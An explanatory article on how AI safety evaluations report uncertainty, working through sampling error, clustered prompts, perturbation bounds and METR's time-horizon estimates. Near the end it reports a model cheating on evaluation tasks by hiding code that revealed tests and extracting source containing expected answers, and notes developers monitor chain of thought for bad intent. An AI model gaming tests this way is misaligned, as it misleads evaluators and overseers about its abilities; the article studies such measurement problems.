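# How AI safety evaluations report robustness and uncertainty: perturbation bounds, bootstrap error and margins

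## What a reported margin is and which errors reduce it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something dangerous, or could do it if someone asked. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run them too. Often the evaluator sends a language model several hundred harmful requests and counts how many it complies with. In other evaluations, the model gets a long task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and the evaluator records how far it gets. In many cases, whether the developer may release the model or must first add safeguards depends on whether the result is above or below a threshold set in advance.

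Every such result contains measurement error. Different test questions, different wording, another grading program or a second run would have produced a somewhat different number. An evaluator who reports that a model is below the limit should therefore also report how far below it the model remains after allowing for those errors. Few evaluators did this until recently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, found error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer evaluations. A later review, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, describes their adoption as uneven.

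### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 harmful prompts and collects one answer to each. A grader (a program, often a language model, that labels each answer as harmful or not) marks 30 answers as harmful, so the measured rate is 6%. The developer has promised not to release a model that answers harmfully more than 10% of the time, so the release threshold is 10%. The raw margin is the difference between the threshold and the measured rate, which here is 4 percentage points.

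Two quantities are subtracted from the margin. The first is an allowance for sampling error, which comes from testing a finite number of prompts. Its usual measure is the standard error, which for a share s of n independent yes-or-no results is √(s(1−s)/n). For a measured rate of 6% on 500 prompts, this is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500) = 0.0106, or 1.06 percentage points. The evaluator only worries about the true rate being higher than the measured one, so a one-sided allowance is enough. In a normal distribution, 95% of the mass lies below the point 1.645 standard errors above the mean, so the allowance is 1.645 × 1.06, or about 1.75 points. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, the measured rate plus this allowance would be at least as high as the true rate in about 95% of the repeats.

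The second deduction is for perturbations, small changes to the input, to the model's parameters or to the settings of the evaluation. The evaluator has to state which changes the finding should survive. That collection is the perturbation set, and in this example it contains every rewording of the prompts that leaves the request the same. A perturbation bound is a limit, proven or assumed, on how far the result can move under any change in the set. Let the bound be 1.5 points, and let it apply to the true rate as well as to the rate on these 500 prompts. (Here it is an assumption, and the margin is only as good as it is.)

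The reported margin is what remains:

4 − 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.75 points.

The margin left after subtracting the errors is positive, so the finding that the model is below the 10% threshold holds. For a model that measured 14%, the evaluator would subtract the same kinds of error from the 4 points above the threshold, and a positive remainder would support the finding that the model is above it.

Evaluators seldom have a perturbation bound, but they can easily get an observed spread, which is how far the result moved under the changes they tried. Suppose an evaluator tries eight rewordings and counts between 27 and 35 harmful answers, so the rate runs from 5.4% to 7.0% and rises by at most 1 point. Subtracting 1 point in place of the 1.5 would give a margin of 1.25, but that margin would not account for untried rewordings, and a ninth might have added 3 points. Part of the spread may also be noise,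 since the model's answers vary from run to run even with the same wording. An observed spread is a bound only when the perturbation set is a short list and the evaluator has tried everything on it, and even then only for these 500 prompts.

### Calculating the sampling error

The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which only approximates the behaviour of a count. For independent yes-or-no trials there is no need to approximate. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the highest true rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still turn up 5% of the time. With k harmful answers in n trials, the upper limit u is the solution of

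Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) uⁱ (1−u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. For 30 in 500 the solution is about 8.05%. The allowance grows from 1.75 to 2.05 points and the reported margin shrinks from 0.75 to about 0.45.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider the exact bound too cautious for everyday use and prefer an approximation, the Wilson score interval, which gives an upper limit of 8.0% here. With 500 prompts and 30 failures, these methods give margins that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. The normal approximation becomes very inaccurate with a few dozen prompts or with no failures at all.

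All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and it is easy to lose track of what the trials were. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a developer's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) that reported 4 flagged prompts out of 328. If the prompts are the trials, the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, which is informative. But the developer sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only how many prompts were flagged. Users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

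The bootstrap reaches the sampling error by brute force, and it also works for results that have no convenient formula. For the running example it goes like this:

1. Take the 500 recorded results, 30 harmful and 470 harmless.
2. Draw 500 of them at random with replacement, so that some prompts enter the new set twice or more and others drop out.
3. Compute the harmful rate in the new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Bowyer and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions.
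5. Sort the resulting rates. The 95th percentile is the one-sided upper limit, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles enclose a two-sided 95% interval.

Here the 95th percentile falls at 39 harmful answers, or 7.8%, close to the 7.75% from the formula. Because the two methods agree, Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and would keep it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests, bootstrap intervals, too, were wrong more often than they should have been. Redrawing from the same prompts adds no information, so if none of the 500 prompts is in Swahili, no redraw will contain a Swahili prompt.

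By choosing to redraw single prompts in step 2, the evaluator treats each prompt as an independent draw from some larger collection. This raises the questions of what that collection is and whether the prompts were in fact drawn individually.

### Accuracy on these questions and accuracy on questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators routinely report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them. The best estimate of both may be the same 6%, but the errors differ.

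A decomposition in Miller's paper shows why. Each prompt has its own long-run rate of harmful answers, x, and any single answer scatters around that rate with some variance σ². The variance of the measured average over n prompts is then

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where Var(x) reflects which prompts happen to be on the list and E[σ²], the average scatter, reflects luck in the answers. An evaluator who cares about the population of prompts must count both terms. For the fixed set only the second term matters, because the list will be the same next time.

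The standard error can come from the choice of prompts or from randomness in the answers, as two hypothetical models show. The first always gives a harmful answer to 30 of the 500 prompts and never to the other 470. Its rate on this fixed set is exactly 6%, so its standard error of 1.06 points comes entirely from the choice of prompts. The second has a 6% chance of giving a harmful answer to every prompt. Its standard error is also 1.06 points but comes entirely from randomness in the answers, and its rate would vary by that much if the same prompts were run again. With one answer per prompt, the data from the two models look identical. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to sample several answers to each prompt. Sampling K answers divides the variance from randomness in the answers, σ², by K but doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where question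 difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeated sampling can remove at most two thirds of the total variance.

Keller and colleagues ran 22 language models on three benchmarks to see how this affects real error bars. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, was too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary of the report, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the population of similar questions. The report recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a regression in which every question has its own random difficulty. The regression gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

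A safety threshold is nearly always about the population of prompts users might send, not these 500 in particular. Miller assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a super-population that is "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of Miller's paper, calls it a "question universe". In reality, a team of people wrote the prompts, and no formula removes this mismatch. The standard error covers random sampling error under Miller's assumption, but not the chance that the team never thought of a whole class of request.

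### When the prompts come in groups

Harmful prompts take a lot of work to write, so evaluators often write relatively few templates and fill each one in several ways. Suppose the 500 prompts come from 50 templates with ten variants each. A model that complies with one variant of a template will probably comply with others, so ten variants provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If ρ is 0.2 in the example and the failure rate is 6%, then once one variant of a template has produced a harmful answer, another variant of the same template has about a 25% chance of doing so.

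The remedy is old. Kish described the loss of precision for survey samples in 1965, and social scientists have long used clustered standard errors. Miller (2024) brought them to language-model evaluation. His formula adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts i and j from the same group. If prompts in a group tend to fail together, the products are positive on average and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the sum is about zero and the ordinary formula returns.

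The example has 50 × 10 × 9 = 4,500 such pairs. The average product is ρ times the variance of a single result, 0.2 × 0.0564 = 0.01128, so the added term is 4,500 × 0.01128 / 500² = 0.000203. Adding this to the ordinary squared error of 0.000113 gives 0.000316, and the square root of that is a standard error of 1.78 points. When all groups have the same size m, a quicker method is to multiply the ordinary variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which multiplies the standard error by √2.8. The 500 prompts therefore give the same precision as about 179 independent ones.

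The one-sided allowance is now 1.645 × 1.78 = 2.92 points, and the reported margin is

4 − 2.92 − 1.5 = −0.42 points.

The finding no longer stands, even though the model, its answers and the threshold are unchanged. The only difference is that the evaluator now accounts for how the prompts were produced. A correlation smaller than 0.2 would also be enough to overturn the finding, because the margin reaches zero at about 0.12.

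Adding prompts raises the margin much less if they come from the old templates than if they come from new ones. With 20 variants of each of the original 50 templates, or 1,000 prompts in all, the margin is still negative at −0.21 (if the rate stays at 6%). With 100 templates and ten variants of each, also 1,000 prompts, it is +0.43. Unlimited variants of the original 50 templates would raise it only to about +0.03.

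Correlations this large occur in practice. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. *Who Gets Named* (2026) has a design close to the running example, with 120 prompts and 20 responses to each. It reports a within-prompt correlation of 0.258 and a design effect of 5.90, which makes its 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions generated from rules, is an extreme case. The correlation within a rule is near 0.9 and the design effect is about 40, which increases the half-width of a 95% interval from 1.2 points to 7.5. A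 small correlation can also matter when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups 12,032 questions into 14 subjects, and for one pair of models a correlation of 0.0002 produces a design effect of 1.19.

In a bootstrap, the evaluator accounts for grouping by changing the resampling unit, which is whatever step 2 of the procedure redraws. In the template example, the evaluator draws 50 templates with replacement and keeps all ten variants of each. By choosing a unit, the evaluator claims that the units are independent of one another and that the finding should extend to new units of the same kind. Redrawing single responses treats each response as independent evidence, a mistake that would have made the intervals in *Who Gets Named* roughly a third too narrow.

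Resampling by the larger unit does not always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by the research proposals they write, compares a bootstrap over 1,200 pairs of proposals with one over the 200 groups that the pairs came from. The group intervals were 11% to 27% wider, and the ranking was the same in all 10,000 redraws. The gaps between those models were larger than the extra error, which is not true of the gap in the running example.

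Using large units leaves fewer of them to resample. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. The 50 templates are right at that minimum, so even the −0.42 may be slightly too favourable to the model. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests language models as a defence against scams and other social engineering, resamples 20 families of scenarios and warns that its intervals describe variation across those families and are not "population-level deployment guarantees". The same caution seems right for most safety benchmarks of this size.

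*evalci* (2026) implements Miller's clustered and paired errors in a Python library. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) derives his estimators for comparing two language models as special cases of a random-effects model that can compare many. Bowyer and colleagues object that his clustered intervals, like ordinary ones, are too narrow when there is little data. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) adds the choice of grader and prompt wording as sources of variance. In his safety and ideology examples, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding test items does not reduce the missing error, so an evaluator can end up with a very precise estimate that would have been different with another grader.

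### Adding the bound in full or in quadrature

So far we have subtracted the full perturbation bound from the raw margin, along with the sampling allowance. Someone trained in a measurement laboratory would probably object. The standard guide in that field, the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2008), recommends a realistic uncertainty and argues against a deliberately "safe" one. Under its rule, the evaluator expresses each independent error as a standard deviation and combines them in quadrature, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. It does this because independent errors rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once.

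A bound is not a standard deviation, and JCGM states that a maximum error put straight into the formula gives a result with an "ill-defined meaning". The evaluator has to convert it first. NIST's *Evaluating uncertainty components* gives the usual recipe: if all one knows is that an error lies between −a and +a, treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of a/√3. For a bound of 1.5 points that is 0.87. Combined with the sampling error it makes √(1.06² + 0.87²) = 1.37 points, and 1.645 times that is an allowance of 2.25. The raw margin of 4 shrinks to 1.75, a full point more than the 0.75 left when the bound comes off in full. (That this equals the earlier sampling allowance is a coincidence.)

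| Percentage points | Independent prompts | 50 templates, ρ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw margin | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Standard error | 1.06 | 1.78 |
| One-sided sampling allowance | 1.75 | 2.92 |
| Reported margin, bound added in full | 0.75 | −0.42 |
| Reported margin, bound in quadrature | 1.75 | 0.75 |

With templates, then, the rule for combining errors decides by itself whether the finding stands.

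Adding the bound in full means claiming, with 95% confidence, that the rate stays below the threshold under every change in the perturbation set, including the worst. This requires no assumption about how likely each change is. If the bound is instead combined in quadrature, the claim covers only a randomly chosen change, and it assumes that upward and downward shifts are equally likely and unrelated to the sampling error.

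NIST attaches a condition to its recipe, "Provided that there is no contradictory information", but in a safety evaluation there often is such information. A person who wants a harmful answer will try one wording after another and keep the one that works. The shift is then at or near +1.5, rather than a random value between −1.5 and +1.5. With independent prompts and the shift at its upper end, adding the quadrature allowance of 2.25 points to the measured rate reaches the true rate only about 76% of the time. The stated 95% is the average over all shifts in the range.

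Systematic bias is less clear-cut. Suppose the grader overlooks one kind of harmful answer, so every measured rate is too low. JCGM tells the evaluator to correct the result for any such effect that is recognised and significant. For an unknown fixed offset, it still allows the evaluator to add the uncertainty in quadrature, using a probability distribution that expresses what the evaluator believes about the offset. This is coherent if "95%" means a degree of belief, but not if it means how often such findings will be right, because the same grader has the same offset in every evaluation and repetition doesn't average it out. A uniform distribution centred on zero is also a poor fit when the evaluator suspects the grader of missing harm, because it treats rates that are too high as being as likely as rates that are too low.

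Adding the errors in full can make the test too strict. If the shift is random, the resulting allowance of 3.25 points covers the true rate about 99% of the time instead of the 95% the evaluator asked for, and some acceptable models will fail. The problem grows quickly with the number of bounds. Four separate bounds of 1.5 points add up to 6 points, which uses up the raw margin before sampling error is included. Combining the same four in quadrature with the sampling error from independent prompts leaves a margin of about 0.66 points. Whether that margin is meaningful depends on who controls the four changes. If one attacker can choose the wording, language, format and system prompt together, the worst cases can occur together and the full sum is the right figure. Quadrature is reasonable for variation that nobody chooses, such as small numerical differences between the machines that run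 the model. An evaluator can use both rules in one calculation as long as the report states which rule was applied to each error.

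## METR's time horizon: bootstrap intervals and modelling choices

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, based on the time a skilled person would need. In spring 2026, its figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was about 12 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR had warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

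METR's interval is wide, but it accounts only for sampling error. METR calculates it using a single curve shape, a fixed human time for each task and a single rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheats. Changing any one of these can move the result by hours.

### From passes and failures to hours

The task set that METR used through the summer of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. A family is a group of similar tasks and has one to twenty members. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks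 and used an expert's value instead.

The AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. In a note of March 2026 on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = σ(β (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

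p-horizon = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model by maximum likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate the fit.

If the slope β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 are 11 h 59 min at 50% and roughly 1 h 10 min at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. On this flatter curve, the predicted success rate is still about 37% at 30 hours, where the task set ends. Most of the curve below 50% therefore lies beyond METR's data, and its position there depends on how the model did on much shorter tasks.

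### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

An evaluator whose prompts come from templates can redraw whole templates. METR's bootstrap does the same with families and then continues downwards, which is why METR calls it hierarchical:

1. Draw families at random with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the curve again and record h.
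5. Repeat many times and read the 95% interval off the sorted values of h.

The upper levels matter because attempts at the same task tend to agree. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Using a different set of tasks could therefore change the results much more than rerunning the same ones would.

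Long tasks do the most to narrow the interval for a strong model, but they are scarce. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The next model, Opus 4.6, passed so many of the long tasks that its upper limit was 5.5 times its estimate.

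The interval estimates how much a result could vary with new tasks of the same kind, and the January update partly tested it. Of the seven models for which METR lists old and new values, six stayed inside their old intervals. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old lower limit of 4.0, although 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set (some in revised form). METR changed its testing software at the same time, but found that this had a relatively small effect. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which the bootstrap doesn't account for.

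### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program was fitting the wrong thing. It should have maximised the weighted log-likelihood. Instead it maximised

10 × Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − β²,

where S is the observed success rate on a task and w is the task's weight. Statisticians call a penalty like β² regularisation, and they use it to keep parameters from taking extreme values. Here it made steep curves expensive, so every fitted curve came out a little flatter than the data warranted.

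For a strong model, most of the data are successes on short and medium tasks. A curve that fits those successes but is too flat reaches 50% too late. In a rough calculation with the 80% horizon held at 70 minutes, a slope of 0.6 gives a 50% horizon of 11.8 hours, while a slope of 0.5 gives 18.7 hours. The actual distortion was smaller, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For weak models, whose data are mostly failures, the penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizon instead. It had lowered the 80% horizon for nearly all models. METR fixed this by raising the factor from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

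The bootstrap did not reveal this error because every resample went through the same penalised fit. The resampled estimates were all off in the same direction, so the whole interval shifted with the main estimate. The bootstrap would also miss any other fault in the model, so METR looked for more.

### Other curves and other selections of tasks

The March note focuses on Opus 4.6 because it was then the model closest to the end of the task set, where estimates depend most on assumptions and least on data.

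A logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models now and then fail an easy one. Maximum likelihood punishes such surprises heavily. If a curve predicts 99.9% and the model manages 90%, the fit improves when the whole curve gets flatter, and a flatter curve pushes the 50% horizon out. METR checked how much this matters by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed everything under 15 minutes. That is a strictly better performance, and yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. (The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.)

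METR then tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit. Some keep the logistic curve but cap success at 99.5%, or give all AI models the same slope. Others replace it with a thicker-tailed curve, a survival model or a simple rolling average. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. For recent models, these methods lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

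METR compared the fits by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The logistic curve with a common slope did best. Under that fit, METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 h 20 min for Opus 4.6, more than three hours below the published value. Nguyen and Fithian also found, independently, that a common slope beat METR's own specification on all but one of twelve measures. They improved on it further by modelling difficulty as a spline (a flexible curve) in log time instead of a straight line. Their spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

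METR also refitted the curve on private tasks alone, because 34 of the 228 tasks are public and models may have seen them in training. For most models this changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon by 40%, to 7 h 11 min. Nearly all of that drop came from five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed, and on three others the success rate rose from 25% or 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

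If that is right, the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result, and the bootstrap already accounts for this because many redraws leave out some of those tasks. Subtracting the drop as well would count the same error twice. If the model did have an unfair advantage on the public tasks, the drop would be a bias, which the interval does not include. METR leans towards the first explanation, and its evidence supports that.

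### Errors in the human times, and SIMEX

The task lengths are themselves rough measurements. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. Only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have measured human times.

These errors don't simply average out, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths include a disproportionate share of overestimates. Overestimating a task's length makes the task more likely to fall in that group. If a task really takes a person 8 hours but METR has recorded it as 16, a pass by Opus 4.6 enters the fit as a success at 16 hours.

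As a crude check for overestimated task lengths, METR changed every length above 8 hours to 8, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. Some models still had horizons above 8 hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons. The cap doesn't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task recorded as 6.

The second check is SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR can't take the noise out of the lengths, but it can put more in, see what that does to the horizon and then project the trend backwards:

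1. Estimate the noise already present. METR puts the standard deviation of the logarithm of a task's length at 0.78/√n for a task with n successful human attempts and at 1.05 for an expert estimate. It assumes no noise in the shortest tasks, which it timed in a different way.
2. Add random noise to the lengths, with λ times the variance already there. Make 200 such data sets for each value of λ and compute the horizon in each.
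3. Fit the trend: horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(bλ).
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for no noise at all. The corrected horizon is the observed one times exp(−b).

For Opus 4.6 the corrected value is 7 h 38 min, 36% below the published one. This corresponds to a b of about 0.45, which means that adding as much noise again as the lengths already contain multiplies the horizon by about 1.57 on average, and removing the existing noise divides it by the same factor. The step from λ = 0 to λ = −1 is an extrapolation, because nobody has data with less noise than the real data. Even when METR simulated added noise, the results varied widely. With λ at about 1, the 95% range ran from no change to a 150% increase. METR says it can't rule out any true reduction between 0 and 60%.

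| Change for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | In the published interval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 h 59 min | |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | about 9 h | No |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | No |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Yes, unless the model had an unfair advantage |
| Lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower (recent models) | No |
| Noise removed by SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | No |
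| SIMEX on private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | In part |

### Whether a wide interval makes up for a one-sided bias

METR concludes that reasonable modelling choices mostly lower the recent 50% horizons but "generally still leave us inside the CIs" (confidence intervals). This holds for Opus 4.6, as every estimate in the table is above the lower limit of 5 hours. Combining SIMEX with the private tasks brings the estimates close to that limit, at 5 h 20 min with the standard curve, 5 h 13 min with the survival model and 5 h 9 min with the 99.5% cap.

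Checking that a corrected estimate stays inside the original interval is also a weak test. The interval describes how far off the estimate might be because METR used these tasks and not others. That error remains after someone corrects the curve or the task lengths, so an evaluator who accepts a correction has to move the interval along with the estimate.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters by working on a log scale, since horizons vary by factors. The lower limit of 5 hours is a factor of 2.4 below the 12-hour estimate. That distance is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is a factor of about 1.56. The SIMEX correction is a factor of 1.57, so if SIMEX is right, the published estimate is too high by about one standard error. Assuming roughly normal errors on the log scale, the lower limit would then be above the true horizon in about 17% of such measurements, instead of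 the 2.5% expected for a 95% interval. With the 60% reduction that METR can't rule out, this would happen more than half the time.

Suppose a developer had a rule that applies to any model with a 50% horizon above 4 hours, and someone wants to show that Opus 4.6 exceeds that threshold. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours is 3 times the threshold. Because the margin is measured on a log scale, errors are accounted for by dividing this ratio, and the result must stay above 1 to support the claim. Dividing by the sampling allowance of 2.4 leaves 1.25, which is still enough. Dividing again by 1.57 for the noise in task lengths leaves 0.80, which is not.

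For someone trying to show that a model is below a limit, however, the bias is conservative, because an estimate that is too high makes this harder to show. If the limit is 40 hours, the published interval doesn't support the claim, because it extends to 66 hours. Lowering the interval by 36% brings its upper end to about 42 hours, which is still slightly above the limit.

Under the JCGM rule, METR would correct for a bias that it recognises, but it has not applied the SIMEX correction to its published figures. That is understandable, because the correction might be anything from 0 to 60%. There is also evidence that some neglected errors go the other way. METR drops failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but a person giving up after six hours is some sign that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon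 trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Multiplying this by the SIMEX result would put Opus 4.6 back at between 9 h 46 min and 11 h 13 min, though whether the two corrections multiply is untested. METR's choice of the geometric mean has a similar effect. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR that the arithmetic mean would have made average task times about 25% longer.

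The bias is therefore probably less one-sided than METR's March tests suggest, but even a wider bootstrap interval doesn't account for it. Independent errors in individual tasks largely cancel, while an error shared by all tasks shifts the result. ErnestScribbler found that adding the uncertainty in the human times to the bootstrap made the intervals only 14% wider, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

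Claims about growth are more reliable. If every recorded task length were too long by the same factor, all horizons would be too long by that factor, and the time they take to double would not change. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length could still make the doubling time wrong, for instance if the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the fastest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

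### The dispute over the 80% horizon

METR publishes the 80% horizon for readers who care more about what a model does reliably. This number is weaker than it looks because the fit has only two parameters and can't follow the upper and lower ends of the success curve separately. As a result, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The METR author just quoted calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". He would prefer a spline but thinks there are too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

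In METR's tests, most changes raised the 80% horizon, some by up to 100%. For a safety threshold, an original estimate that is too low is more concerning than one that is too high, because it makes the model look further below the limit than it is.

A critic outside METR argued instead that the 80% time horizons are much too high. He refitted the data with a Bayesian model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, and found that they differ widely. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. "80% success" can then mean either that the model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or that it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second is harder to reach, because an unusually easy task can raise an 80% success rate by at most 20 points, while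 an unusually hard one can lower it by up to 80. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated a horizon of 21 minutes under the first meaning and 0.8 minutes under the second. METR's figure was about 15 minutes, which he took to have roughly the first meaning.

A statistician who works with METR agreed that the second meaning is the right one, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that the critic's model counted errors in estimated task lengths as differences in difficulty, because it used a single spread for all tasks, including those with only an estimated length. His own model treated those tasks separately. He and a METR researcher also pointed out that METR's curve is fitted to every attempt at every task, hard and easy, and so is closer to the second meaning. The critic withdrew his claim that METR's figure has the first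 meaning, but he doubted that a fit can capture the second without explicitly modelling the differences between tasks.

The critic's very low figures now look doubtful, since part of the spread behind them is probably error in the estimated times. The reply doesn't establish the higher figures either, because most of the longest tasks have no measured time to check against. Two competent analyses of the same data have changed the estimated 80% horizon in opposite directions, one of them by a factor of more than ten. METR's bootstrap doesn't account for the choice between these analyses or for the missing times.

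### At the edge of the task set

In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June, it encountered a problem it had not tested in March.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon depends on what one does with these attempts:

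| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | not given |

Both 71 and 270 hours are far outside the published interval of 5 to 40 hours, because that interval assumes the standard scoring rule. Leaving the attempts out also removes all data for several of the long tasks that constrain the curve, which is why the upper limit is more than a year of round-the-clock work.

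When a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. The resulting estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours can't safely be treated as lower and upper bounds, because extra successes don't always raise the fitted curve's 50% horizon. In the test on Opus 4.6, extra successes on short tasks lowered it.

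METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It still judged, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement may well be correct, but the time horizon adds almost no support for it. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions at their request.

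A second such case involves a different kind of time horizon, which measures how hard a problem a language model can solve without writing out its reasoning. This matters for safety because developers look for signs of bad intentions in the chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning that models usually write before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post of September 2026, measures this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using benchmarks from an earlier study. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and most of the others were also short, so the benchmarks gave little evidence of where the model starts to fail.

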